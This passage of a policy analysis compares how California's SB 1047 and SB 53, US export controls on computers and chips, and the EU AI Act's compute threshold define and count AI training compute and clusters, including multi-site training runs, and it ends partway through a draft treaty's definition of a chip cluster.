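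Wiener wanted the checks to help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". The federal plan for customer reports covered only foreign customers, whereas SB 1047 also covered domestic ones, which would have made it harder for a foreign buyer to avoid the checks by using a US company as a front. But the checks would probably have been better at documenting honest customers than at stopping dishonest ones, because hostile customers are the most likely to lie about their purpose, and the bill explicitly required operators to validate the information only when a customer came back for another large job.

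### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill over its general approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) quotes a passage of his veto message in which he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He also argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

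That last argument would also count against a cluster threshold, which selects hardware by size. But Newsom did not object specifically to checking cloud customers, and he did not discuss how the bill defined a cluster. The veto is therefore little evidence of whether a bill containing only the customer checks would have become law.

### SB 53 and CalCompute

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on them, and Newsom signed it that September. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency, requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

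SB 53 does not define a computing cluster and places no duties on companies that operate one. Its computing threshold applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer using either the three campuses or the sixty sites would exceed that threshold.

A revenue threshold does affect the examples. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed applying the bill's duties only to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening start-ups. The signed law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million. A large company training on the three campuses would probably exceed this threshold, but a group of volunteers training the same model across the sixty sites probably would not.

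Dropping the customer checks also removed a possible source of evidence about who had passed 10^26 operations. The July 2025 version of SB 53 allowed the Attorney General to revise the definition of a large developer, and required the office to consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer was covered. Outsiders could have used records from cluster operators to check this, but the bill did not provide for them.

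SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups access to hardware that only large companies can otherwise afford. The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the gap with a newspaper report that Meta was seeking 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 1047 but welcomed its CalCompute provision.

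The July 2025 version of SB 53 set up a 14-member group from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technology to plan CalCompute. Their plan, due by 1 January 2027, must cover the cluster's costs, funding, management and who may use it. The work depends on funding from the legislature, and CalCompute would preferably be based within the University of California. The bill sets no minimum speed or network bandwidth, so CalCompute could be far smaller than the clusters SB 1047 was meant to cover. Even a very large public cluster would probably have been exempt from SB 1047's customer checks, because SB 1047's definition of a "person" extends only to nongovernmental organisations.

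### Other states

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates the developers of the most powerful models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not require cluster operators to check their customers. It is less certain whether Illinois's SB 315 or any of the laws California passed in 2026 impose such a duty.

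## Export controls that measured distance and network speed

US export officials were deciding how to rate connected processors long before the 2023 executive order. Companies needed a licence to ship computers above a certain speed to certain countries, and a fast computer can contain hundreds of processors, so the rules had to define their combined speed. Officials tried a lower rating for processors joined by slow links, later a limit on physical volume, and finally a minimum transfer rate for individual chips.

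### A discount for slow links

For more than a decade before 2006, the official measure of computer performance was composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that replaced CTP for computers, contains the CTP formula and the values given below.

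An exporter first rated each processor, multiplying its calculating rate by a factor for the length of the numbers it worked with:

**factor = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)**

The export controls counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The 2023 executive order has no such adjustment, so the number of chips needed to reach its threshold varies widely with the precision of the operations counted.

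The exporter then ranked the processors from fastest to slowest and added up their ratings, written TP. Every processor after the first had a coefficient C:

**CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ**

For processors that shared memory, C was normally 0.75. For processors connected by data channels, it depended on the speed of the channels and the number of processors:

**C = b × k, where k = S ÷ 20, but never more than 1**

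S is the combined speed of a processor's channels in megabytes per second. A processor with 20 megabytes per second (160 Mbit/s) got full credit for its links. The base value b was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for processors 33 to 64, 0.45 for processors 65 to 256, and 0.30 for the rest. The values presumably declined because it is hard to keep many processors busy on one task.

If a machine has 40 processors, each rated at 40 MTOPS, the ratings add up to 1,600 MTOPS. The table shows the machine's CTP at three link speeds.

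| Links per processor | k | Each of processors 2 to 32 adds | Each of processors 33 to 40 adds | CTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 0.0625 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 110 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 0.625 | 18.8 | 15 | 741 |
| 160 Mbit/s or more | 1 | 30 | 24 | 1,162 |

Until 1998, the main control on computers began at 260 MTOPS, so the machine with the slowest links would have fallen below the threshold and the other two above it. A slow link reduced a processor's contribution but did not eliminate it. Under the executive order, a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s does not join two machines into one cluster at all, while a slightly faster link joins them fully.

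The formula itself had a sharp threshold, however. If processors 2 to 12 were each rated above 50 MTOPS, the exporter had to leave out k for them. Twelve processors of 40 MTOPS on 10 Mbit/s links have a CTP of 61. Making each processor 50% faster, at 60 MTOPS, raises the CTP to 555, about nine times as high.

The fixed value of 20 megabytes per second also became outdated. A 10 Gbit/s business internet line is more than 60 times as fast, so every link in the three-campus and sixty-site examples would get full credit. Almost all the processors rank below 256th, so each example would count at about 30% of its combined speed, before the adjustment for number length. A single hall with the same chips would get the same result, because the formula has no term for distance.

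A modern regulator could choose a new reference speed, but would struggle to find one that matched what the sites can do together. If a 100 Gbit/s connection counted in full, a site with a 10 Gbit/s line would count for a tenth or less. But if the sixty sites need about 2.2 times the computing of a single cluster, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, they should count at about 45% of their combined speed, or 0.55 × 10^20 OP/s. The right discount would change whenever training methods improved.

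### Ordinary machines and the 2006 formula

Exporters had to add up processors only if they were specially designed to work together, or used specially designed hardware to do so. This rule suited supercomputers that one manufacturer built and sold as a unit, but was poorly suited to commodity clusters, which a buyer could assemble from widely available computers and network parts.

In 2004, the Departments of Defense and Energy assessed what computers the government itself used and how they performed on benchmark tests. The agencies involved concluded that CTP had not kept up with computer design. It overrated cheap processors, partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate a machine's scientific performance by a factor of two. It arguably underrated vector computers. These specialised machines apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and officials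 considered them more important for national security.

Commodity clusters were also hard to keep from other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to Chinese ones on the Top 500 list of the world's fastest computers. The control level had already risen from its original 260 MTOPS to 2,000 in 1998 and 190,000 by 2006.

Since 1999, people had proposed alternatives, from a simple count of processors to formulas that included the speed of memory or of the links between processors. The bureau rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Similar problems of definition later arose in disputes over what a 100 or 300 Gbit/s link means.

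The replacement was adjusted peak performance, or APP, which took effect on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains the calculation to exporters. For each processor, R is the peak speed in 64-bit or longer numbers, in units of 10^12 operations per second, and W is a weight:

**APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ**

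The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The new control level was 0.75. A non-vector computer reached that level at 2.5 × 10^12 OP/s, and a vector computer reached it at a third of that speed.

Under the notes to APP, exporters were not to add up processors connected by local or wide area networks, or by any connection implemented in software. APP had no discount for slow links. The three campuses would not be counted together under this rule, and nor would the sixty sites, because the fibre and internet lines between them are wide area networks. But the rule could also split a cluster in a single hall if its servers communicated over a local network. Officials could accept this because they wanted to control specialised machines, and requiring licences for ordinary servers would have done little to prevent foreigners from obtaining clusters.

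A separate entry on the control list covered devices specially designed to link computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second (10 Gbit/s), but not ordinary network cards.

The bureau expected the 2006 change to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90%, which meant only six fewer in half a year. Faster hardware soon made the new threshold obsolete too. According to a comment the bureau summarised in 2023, the APP threshold stood at 29 and was about to rise to 70.

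### A supercomputer in 41,600 cubic feet

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China, citing their use in nuclear weapons design, other military work and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 OP/s) in 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops (2 × 10^17 OP/s) in 32-bit numbers, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope".

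The first official note bases the volume on racks measuring 4 by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high. Each takes up 104 cubic feet, so 400 of them fill 41,600 cubic feet and cover 6,400 square feet, or about 600 square metres. The envelope may include empty floor between racks and extend over adjacent floors. The second note describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled computing cores in many racks, connected in parallel by a network.

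The notes explain the size of the envelope but not its purpose. The envelope is presumably a proxy for short cables, since machines in such a small space can exchange data with almost no delay. The definition sets no minimum link speed. It also doesn't depend on whether a data centre is a hall, a building or a campus, because a volume can be measured on a floor plan.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the whole system must fit inside the envelope, or whether it is enough for part of it to reach the threshold speed within that volume. On the first reading, a very large supercomputer that filled several halls would fall outside the definition. The second reading makes more sense, since the rule was meant to restrict the most powerful machines.

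NVIDIA's H100 has a peak speed of 67 × 10^12 OP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. Reaching the executive order's threshold takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The export definition therefore covers far smaller installations. The chips don't have to be packed tightly either, since 1,500 chips spread over 400 rack spaces is fewer than four per space, and a standard H100 server holds eight.

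If the three campuses were in China, each would almost certainly qualify as a supercomputer by itself, so the distance between them would make no difference. A campus's 15,000 Rubin GPUs would reach 100 petaflops if each performed only 6.7 × 10^12 64-bit operations per second, a tenth of what the older H100 can do. The GPUs would also fit in the envelope, which has room for 400 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin racks, while a campus needs about 210.

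Whether each of the sixty sites would qualify depends on its chips. A site of 2 × 10^18 OP/s built from about 2,000 H100s would perform 135 petaflops in 64-bit numbers and qualify. If it had 500 Rubin GPUs instead, each would have to perform 200 × 10^12 64-bit operations per second, three times as many as an H100, for the site to reach the 100-petaflop threshold. That is doubtful, because AI chips have gained most of their recent speed in short number formats. The definition could therefore include one site and exclude another that is equally useful for training.

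An export rule can work as long as each campus meets the definition on its own. Anyone who knowingly supplies controlled parts for such a campus needs a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. Officials would still need the campuses' combined speed and details of the network to estimate how large a model the owner could train, and the definition does not provide these. A reporting rule could take the same approach by setting a low threshold for each site, as Chaudhry suggested for the Commerce proposal, but this would produce many more reports.

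Sellers, however, have trouble applying a threshold to a whole installation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites a commenter who warned that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller computer and quietly upgrade it past the threshold later with parts from other suppliers. The buyer's statement at the time of sale would then be out of date. A cluster's owner, who would file the report under a reporting rule, does not have this problem.

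Another commenter noted that Chinese customers could rent computing power in other countries instead of buying it. The supercomputer control applied only to machines located in China or destined for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. The 2022 rule also let the bureau act outside the numerical definition by notifying a particular company that it needed a licence to supply a particular customer, if there was an unacceptable risk that the goods would end up in a supercomputer.

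### A minimum transfer rate for chips

The same 2022 rule restricted individual chips. The main entry applied to a chip only if it met two conditions:

1. Its total transfer rate to and from other chips, excluding memory, was at least 600 gigabytes per second. This counts both directions, so it corresponds to 2,400 Gbit/s each way.
2. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, was at least 4,800.

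A chip meets the second condition with 300 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit numbers or 600 × 10^12 in 8-bit numbers. If the formats give different products, the exporter must use the highest, and speedups from sparsity don't count. The Commerce Department therefore had a workable answer to both questions a year before the executive order, which left them open. Rubin's 17.5 × 10^15 OP/s in 8-bit numbers gives a product of 140,000, or 29 times the threshold.

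The transfer-rate condition was presumably meant to single out chips that can work together in large numbers. But a manufacturer can change the rate without changing how fast the chip calculates. NVIDIA's A100, its leading data-centre chip before the H100, met both conditions. Within weeks of the rule, NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a lower transfer rate. The table uses NVIDIA's published speeds and includes the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market.

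| | Speed in 16-bit numbers | Speed × bits | Transfer rate, both directions | Covered in October 2022? | Covered after the 2023 change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 10^12 OP/s | 4,992 | 600 gigabytes per second | yes | yes |
| A800 | 312 × 10^12 OP/s | 4,992 | 400 gigabytes per second | no | yes |
| H20 | 148 × 10^12 OP/s | 2,368 | 900 gigabytes per second | no | no |

The slower links made a modest difference to training. Sending 200 GB takes 0.67 seconds from an A100 and 1 second from an A800. The slowdown mainly affects tensor parallelism, because traffic between servers or sites goes through separate network equipment. NVIDIA also made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

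In October 2023, the bureau deleted the paragraph containing the 600-gigabyte condition and based the entry on *total processing performance*, which again multiplies speed by number length. A chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China whatever its transfer rate, so the A800 was covered. The new entry also used performance per unit of chip area, which extended the controls to some smaller chips that buyers could combine in place of a large one.

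One passage of the 2023 document seems to contradict this. Replying to a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of the transfer rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the entry no longer contains it. The bureau may have confused the entry with a lower tier of controls, which had a transfer-rate limit of 150 gigabytes per second.

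The bureau made the changes to make the controls more effective and the calculations simpler. Exporters had complained that they didn't know how to add up transfer rates over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, and that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The A800 was probably the more important reason for dropping the condition, since it offered Chinese buyers the computing speed the rule was supposed to deny them.

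### Why owners of clusters have less reason to redesign

Companies have much less incentive to rearrange their clusters to avoid a reporting rule than NVIDIA had to design the A800. For NVIDIA, a chip above the threshold meant losing most sales in a large market, and one design change preserved those sales. Under the 2024 Commerce proposal, the owner of a large cluster could have kept building and using it as before, so dividing it among several sites would have saved only some paperwork.

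The incentive grows if a report has further consequences. Under SB 1047, for example, some customers might have avoided a provider that had to question them and keep records. A company may also want to keep its plans from the government or competitors, and someone deliberately training a dangerous model has reasons unrelated to paperwork. Reporting and licensing rules can also overlap. A 1997 defence law made US exporters report on certain fast computers after delivery, in addition to the licence requirement.

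An owner that uses several campuses to get enough land and electricity can fall outside a rule's definition of a cluster without trying to avoid a report. The three campuses resemble the A800 in that they fall outside the executive order's test but lose little of their ability to train a model.

The Commerce Department could fix the chip rule by deleting the network condition, because a chip's speed can be measured on its own. The same fix would not work for a cluster rule, because without a network condition the rule would have to count every machine a company owns.

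## The EU AI Act: counting the training compute of the model

The EU AI Act's test for the most powerful models counts the operations used to train a model, whatever hardware performed them, so regulators don't have to decide which machines belong together. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025.

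### More than 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

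Article 51 sets no conditions on the machines' location, link speed or ownership. Its threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the 2023 US executive order and California's SB 53.

The only location that matters is where the model is offered. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A US company with no chips in Europe is therefore a provider if it offers its model there, while a company that trains a model on European machines but offers it only in Asia is not. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A cluster-level rule could require a report on the hardware used for the model offered only in Asia and for the research and prototype models.

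The European Commission explained how it interprets these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission also sets a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Two models trained over the internet, Covenant-72B and Consilience, meet this criterion, but INTELLECT-1 does not. If the organisers placed the two larger models on the EU market, they would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, even if they released the models under a free and open-source licence.

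### Changes to the threshold

The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and it can do so by a delegated act, without a new law. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory introduction (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), describes 10^25 as an initial figure that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. Meanwhile, the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would multiply it by sixteen in two years. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

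In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. It did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission's website still showed that version in late November. The Commission appears not to have adopted a separate delegated act since July, but this is less certain.

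### Notice before training starts

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. The provider usually knows in advance, because it has to reserve computing capacity long before a large run. The Commission therefore expects it to estimate the total compute before training begins and to notify then if the estimate is above 10^25. If the estimate is lower, the provider must track the actual figure for as long as the model exists.

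Early notice is important because large clusters pass this threshold quickly. The three campuses can perform 10^25 operations in less than two days. If their owner waited until the model had passed the threshold and then took the full two weeks to give notice, the run would have reached about 10^26 operations by then.

The notification must include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of the method. A provider that used the hardware-based method would presumably reveal how many chips it used and for how long. The guidelines don't require providers to say where the chips are or who owns them.

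A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the standard rises from year to year. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have a reasonable case today, since xAI's Grok 4 was trained with about forty times as many. Safety measures don't help the argument, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

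The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not cover the hardware used to train them.

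### What counts towards the total

For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission counts, in principle, all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. It considers the model to be the same model from the start of the main training run onward, so any further training by the provider adds to the total, even after release.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and all later training by the provider | Tests and safety evaluations |
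| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of separate models whose parameters the developer merges or averages | Training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Research experiments and failed data-generation experiments that only taught the staff something |
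| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on only the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same reasoning should apply to the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning, so the compute of remote machines that only generate attempts would count toward the total.

In a low-communication training run such as DiLoCo, each site trains a separate copy of the model. Under the guidelines' rule on merging, the compute used to train all the copies counts towards the final model. Without that rule, an owner could claim that each site had trained a model of its own.

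It is harder to decide which compute to count in open projects. Suppose 30 participants in a run like Covenant-72B submit updates and the validating program uses 20. The ten rejected updates changed no parameters, which is a reason to leave out the compute spent on them. But the program needed all 30 updates to choose the best 20, just as the developer in the Commission's example needed all 100 samples. Counting all 30 makes the total 1.5 times as large as counting only 20, which only matters for a run close to the threshold.

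### Two ways to estimate it

A provider may use any method that it considers, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission describes two common approaches.

The hardware-based approach is the familiar product of peak speed, utilisation and time, with the peak speed written as the number of chips, N, times the speed of each chip, H:

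**C = N × L × H × U**

L is the time in seconds and U is the average utilisation. The Commission applies this formula to an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 seconds of work on a single chip. With a peak speed of 300 × 10^12 OP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10^23 operations.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. This suits methods that let sites join or leave during training. If all sixty sites trained for 10 days at 30% utilisation and only forty of them continued for another 20 days, the first period would contribute 3.1 × 10^25 operations and the second 4.1 × 10^25, for a total of 7.3 × 10^25 when the unrounded figures are added. A regulator applying a cluster-level rule would have to decide whether the cluster had sixty sites or forty.

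For a mixture of chip types, the guidelines recommend a weighted average of their peak speeds. This can give an inaccurate total if utilisation also differs between sites. Suppose one site has 10,000 chips of 4 × 10^15 OP/s at 20% utilisation and another has 10,000 older chips of 1 × 10^15 OP/s at 40%. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second. Using the average speed and a simple average of the two utilisation figures gives 1.5 × 10^19, which is 25% too high and close to the maximum permitted error. Calculating each site separately and adding the results avoids this error.

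The architecture-based approach starts from the model. For a typical large language model that uses all its parameters for every token, it comes down to the formula already used for the internet runs:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The formula doesn't include chips, links or buildings, so a developer with sixty sites adds up the tokens processed at each one and gets the same result as if a single site had processed them all.

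The two approaches can give different totals when developers save memory by deleting intermediate results and recalculating them later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass through the model, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The provider may leave out the extra third, but a hardware-based estimate includes it unless the provider adjusts the utilisation figure.

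Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever the number format. This removes the uncertainty that made the US speed thresholds hard to apply. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may finish training sooner, but the compute estimate, 6 × P × D, stays the same for the same model and text.

### The two examples over 30 days

The table assumes 40% utilisation for the three campuses and 30% for the sixty sites, where slower links and uneven hardware would probably leave more chips idle. Chip speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

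| | Three-campus example | Sixty-site example |
|---|---|---|
| Combined peak speed | 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s | 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s |
| Useful operations per second | 7.2 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^19 |
| Training compute after 30 days | 1.9 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Time to pass 10^25 | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| Text for a model with a trillion parameters | 31 trillion tokens | 16 trillion tokens |

The first run exceeds the EU threshold by a factor of 19 and the second by a factor of 9, so a 30% error in either estimate would not put that run below it. The sixty sites would pass 10^25 operations within the month even at a utilisation of just over 3%. The number of sites affects the total only through utilisation, so a single hall with the same chips and the same utilisation would perform the same number of operations.

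The US state laws and the proposal by Erben and colleagues set the threshold at 10^26. The three campuses would still exceed that within the month, and the sixty sites would need 32 days to reach it.

The EU threshold of 10^25 operations also covers training runs on much smaller clusters than the US definitions do. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of about 2,400 Rubin GPUs, with a speed of just under 10^19 OP/s, can perform 10^25 operations in 30 days. Its speed is about a tenth of the threshold in the executive order. If the EU wanted a list of all clusters able to train such a model in a month, it would need the lower threshold that Chaudhry suggested to the Commerce Department.

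### Training by someone other than the original provider

Many developers start from a model that another company has published. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the three campuses had trained a model with 1.9 × 10^26 operations and released it, another developer would become a provider by modifying it with more than about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. That would take 20 days on hardware like that at the sixty sites. A developer who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 26 hours on the sixty sites. The modified model is then also classed as having systemic risk, and its new provider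 must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more operations. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third criterion works better for a single company adapting a model than for a community in which groups continue the training one after another. If three independent groups each add a fifth of the original compute, none reaches a third, although together they have added three fifths. The guidelines don't discuss this case, but the Commission could still treat the last group as the provider, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

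### Who answers for the model

A regulator applying a cluster-level rule at least knows that the building has an owner. A model-level rule depends on finding the provider, which is easy for the three campuses if one company trains and sells the model. The guidelines also cover several arrangements under which the sixty sites could be operating.

| Arrangement | Provider |
|---|---|
| One company owns the sites and releases the model | that company |
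| Sixty owners train the model on behalf of a company, which releases it | the company |
| A consortium or collaborative has its members develop the model and releases it | usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A loose network with no coordinator | unclear |

Owners who only contribute machines are therefore unlikely to be providers. The website that hosts the finished model is not a provider either, because the guidelines treat the developer who uploads the model as its provider. The Commission decides each case involving a collaborative individually.

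A network of volunteers might also fall outside these duties if its work is not commercial. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. Whether a project that pays its participants through a blockchain, as Covenant did, is commercial could depend on who profits from the model.

If a model's original developer has clearly excluded its use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. It would then have to report the compute of a training run it had no part in. It could estimate the figure with the architecture-based method if it knew the number of training tokens, which is often a trade secret.

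### A figure from the developer

The provider calculates the training compute, chooses the method and reports the result. These articles do not require cloud companies or data-centre operators to send the Commission their own figures. (Data centres report their energy use under separate EU law.) Ansari's criticism that regulators have no independent technical means of checking declared compute therefore applies fully to the EU.

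Spreading a run over several suppliers makes outside checks harder. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training from a system's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the accuracy falls when several suppliers share a run. Nobody has systematically tested the software against workloads disguised as something else. It also identifies the kind of work without counting the operations.

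Officials can still check whether a figure is plausible. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that has a trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Dividing by 6 × 10^12 gives 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers now use more text than that for models with a thousandth of the parameters, and one of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. An official would have good reason to ask for the provider's training records.

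The Commission can act without proving the exact number of operations. The criteria for designating a model, in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), allow it to infer training compute from the run's cost, duration or energy consumption. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can start the designation process. If a provider fails to make a required notification, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, whose duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

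### Powers to ask, test and fine

For the first year the Commission could receive notifications but not punish anyone for staying silent. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The article doesn't cover the provider's suppliers, so the Commission can't use it to make a cloud company hand over its customer records. It could, however, ask the provider for its cloud invoices, which would show how many chip-hours the provider bought and from whom. The invoices could serve as a partial check on a run spread over several suppliers, but they wouldn't include machines lent by volunteers.

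If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the details. The Commission can request source code, the model's parameters, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and as much internal access as the provider's employees have.

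These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how much compute was used to train it. An expert can get P in the formula from the parameters, but not D, and the machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it. Internal access might include the training logs, from which an expert could reconstruct the number of tokens, the chips and the dates.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses a request or supplies misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. This gives a large company a strong reason to report its compute accurately, even though the Commission can't measure it directly.

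The threat of a fine is much weaker against a loose network. If a provider has no legal personality, Article 91 requires its representatives, by law or under its statutes, to answer the Commission's requests for information. A few dozen hardware owners who coordinate through software may have neither statutes nor a representative, so it's hard to see whom the Commission would fine.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office first holds technical discussions with providers and uses its formal powers if these are not sufficient. The first formal requests for information followed within weeks, on 29 August 2026 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

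According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, was about training compute. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has begun to use its powers, but apparently not yet to check whether a declared number of operations is correct.

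### Compute as a measure of risk

The Center for Data Innovation's objection to the Commerce proposal, that computing is a poor measure of risk, applies to the EU threshold too. For example, when a model learns from the outputs of a bigger one, its count doesn't include the operations used to train the bigger model. Low-communication training can instead make the count overstate the risk. If the sixty sites need 2.2 times as many operations as a single cluster to train an equally good model, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, their 9.3 × 10^25 operations are equivalent to about 4.2 × 10^25 in a single cluster.

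The European Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It defends the measure because it combines model size and the amount of data, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training. The threshold also creates only a presumption, which providers can contest, and the Commission can designate models below it.

Counting a model's training compute is a better way to decide which developers should have safety duties than a cluster threshold, because test results from the finished model could correct a wrong classification. A list of clusters could still provide the outside check that the EU system lacks.

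## Proposed replacements: counting by use, owner, chip or electricity

A list of clusters can serve as a check on developers only if it includes machines at different sites that work together. Several proposals would identify large amounts of computing power by which machines work on the same task, who rents them, who holds the chips, or how much electricity a site draws, regardless of whether the machines share a building.

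### Machines that work together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the US and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce these limits, governments would register every "covered chip cluster" and keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

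The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the dense 16-bit speed of one H100 chip. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed (about 1.6 × 10^16 OP/s) or memory (1,280 GB). Chips count as a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They stand in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
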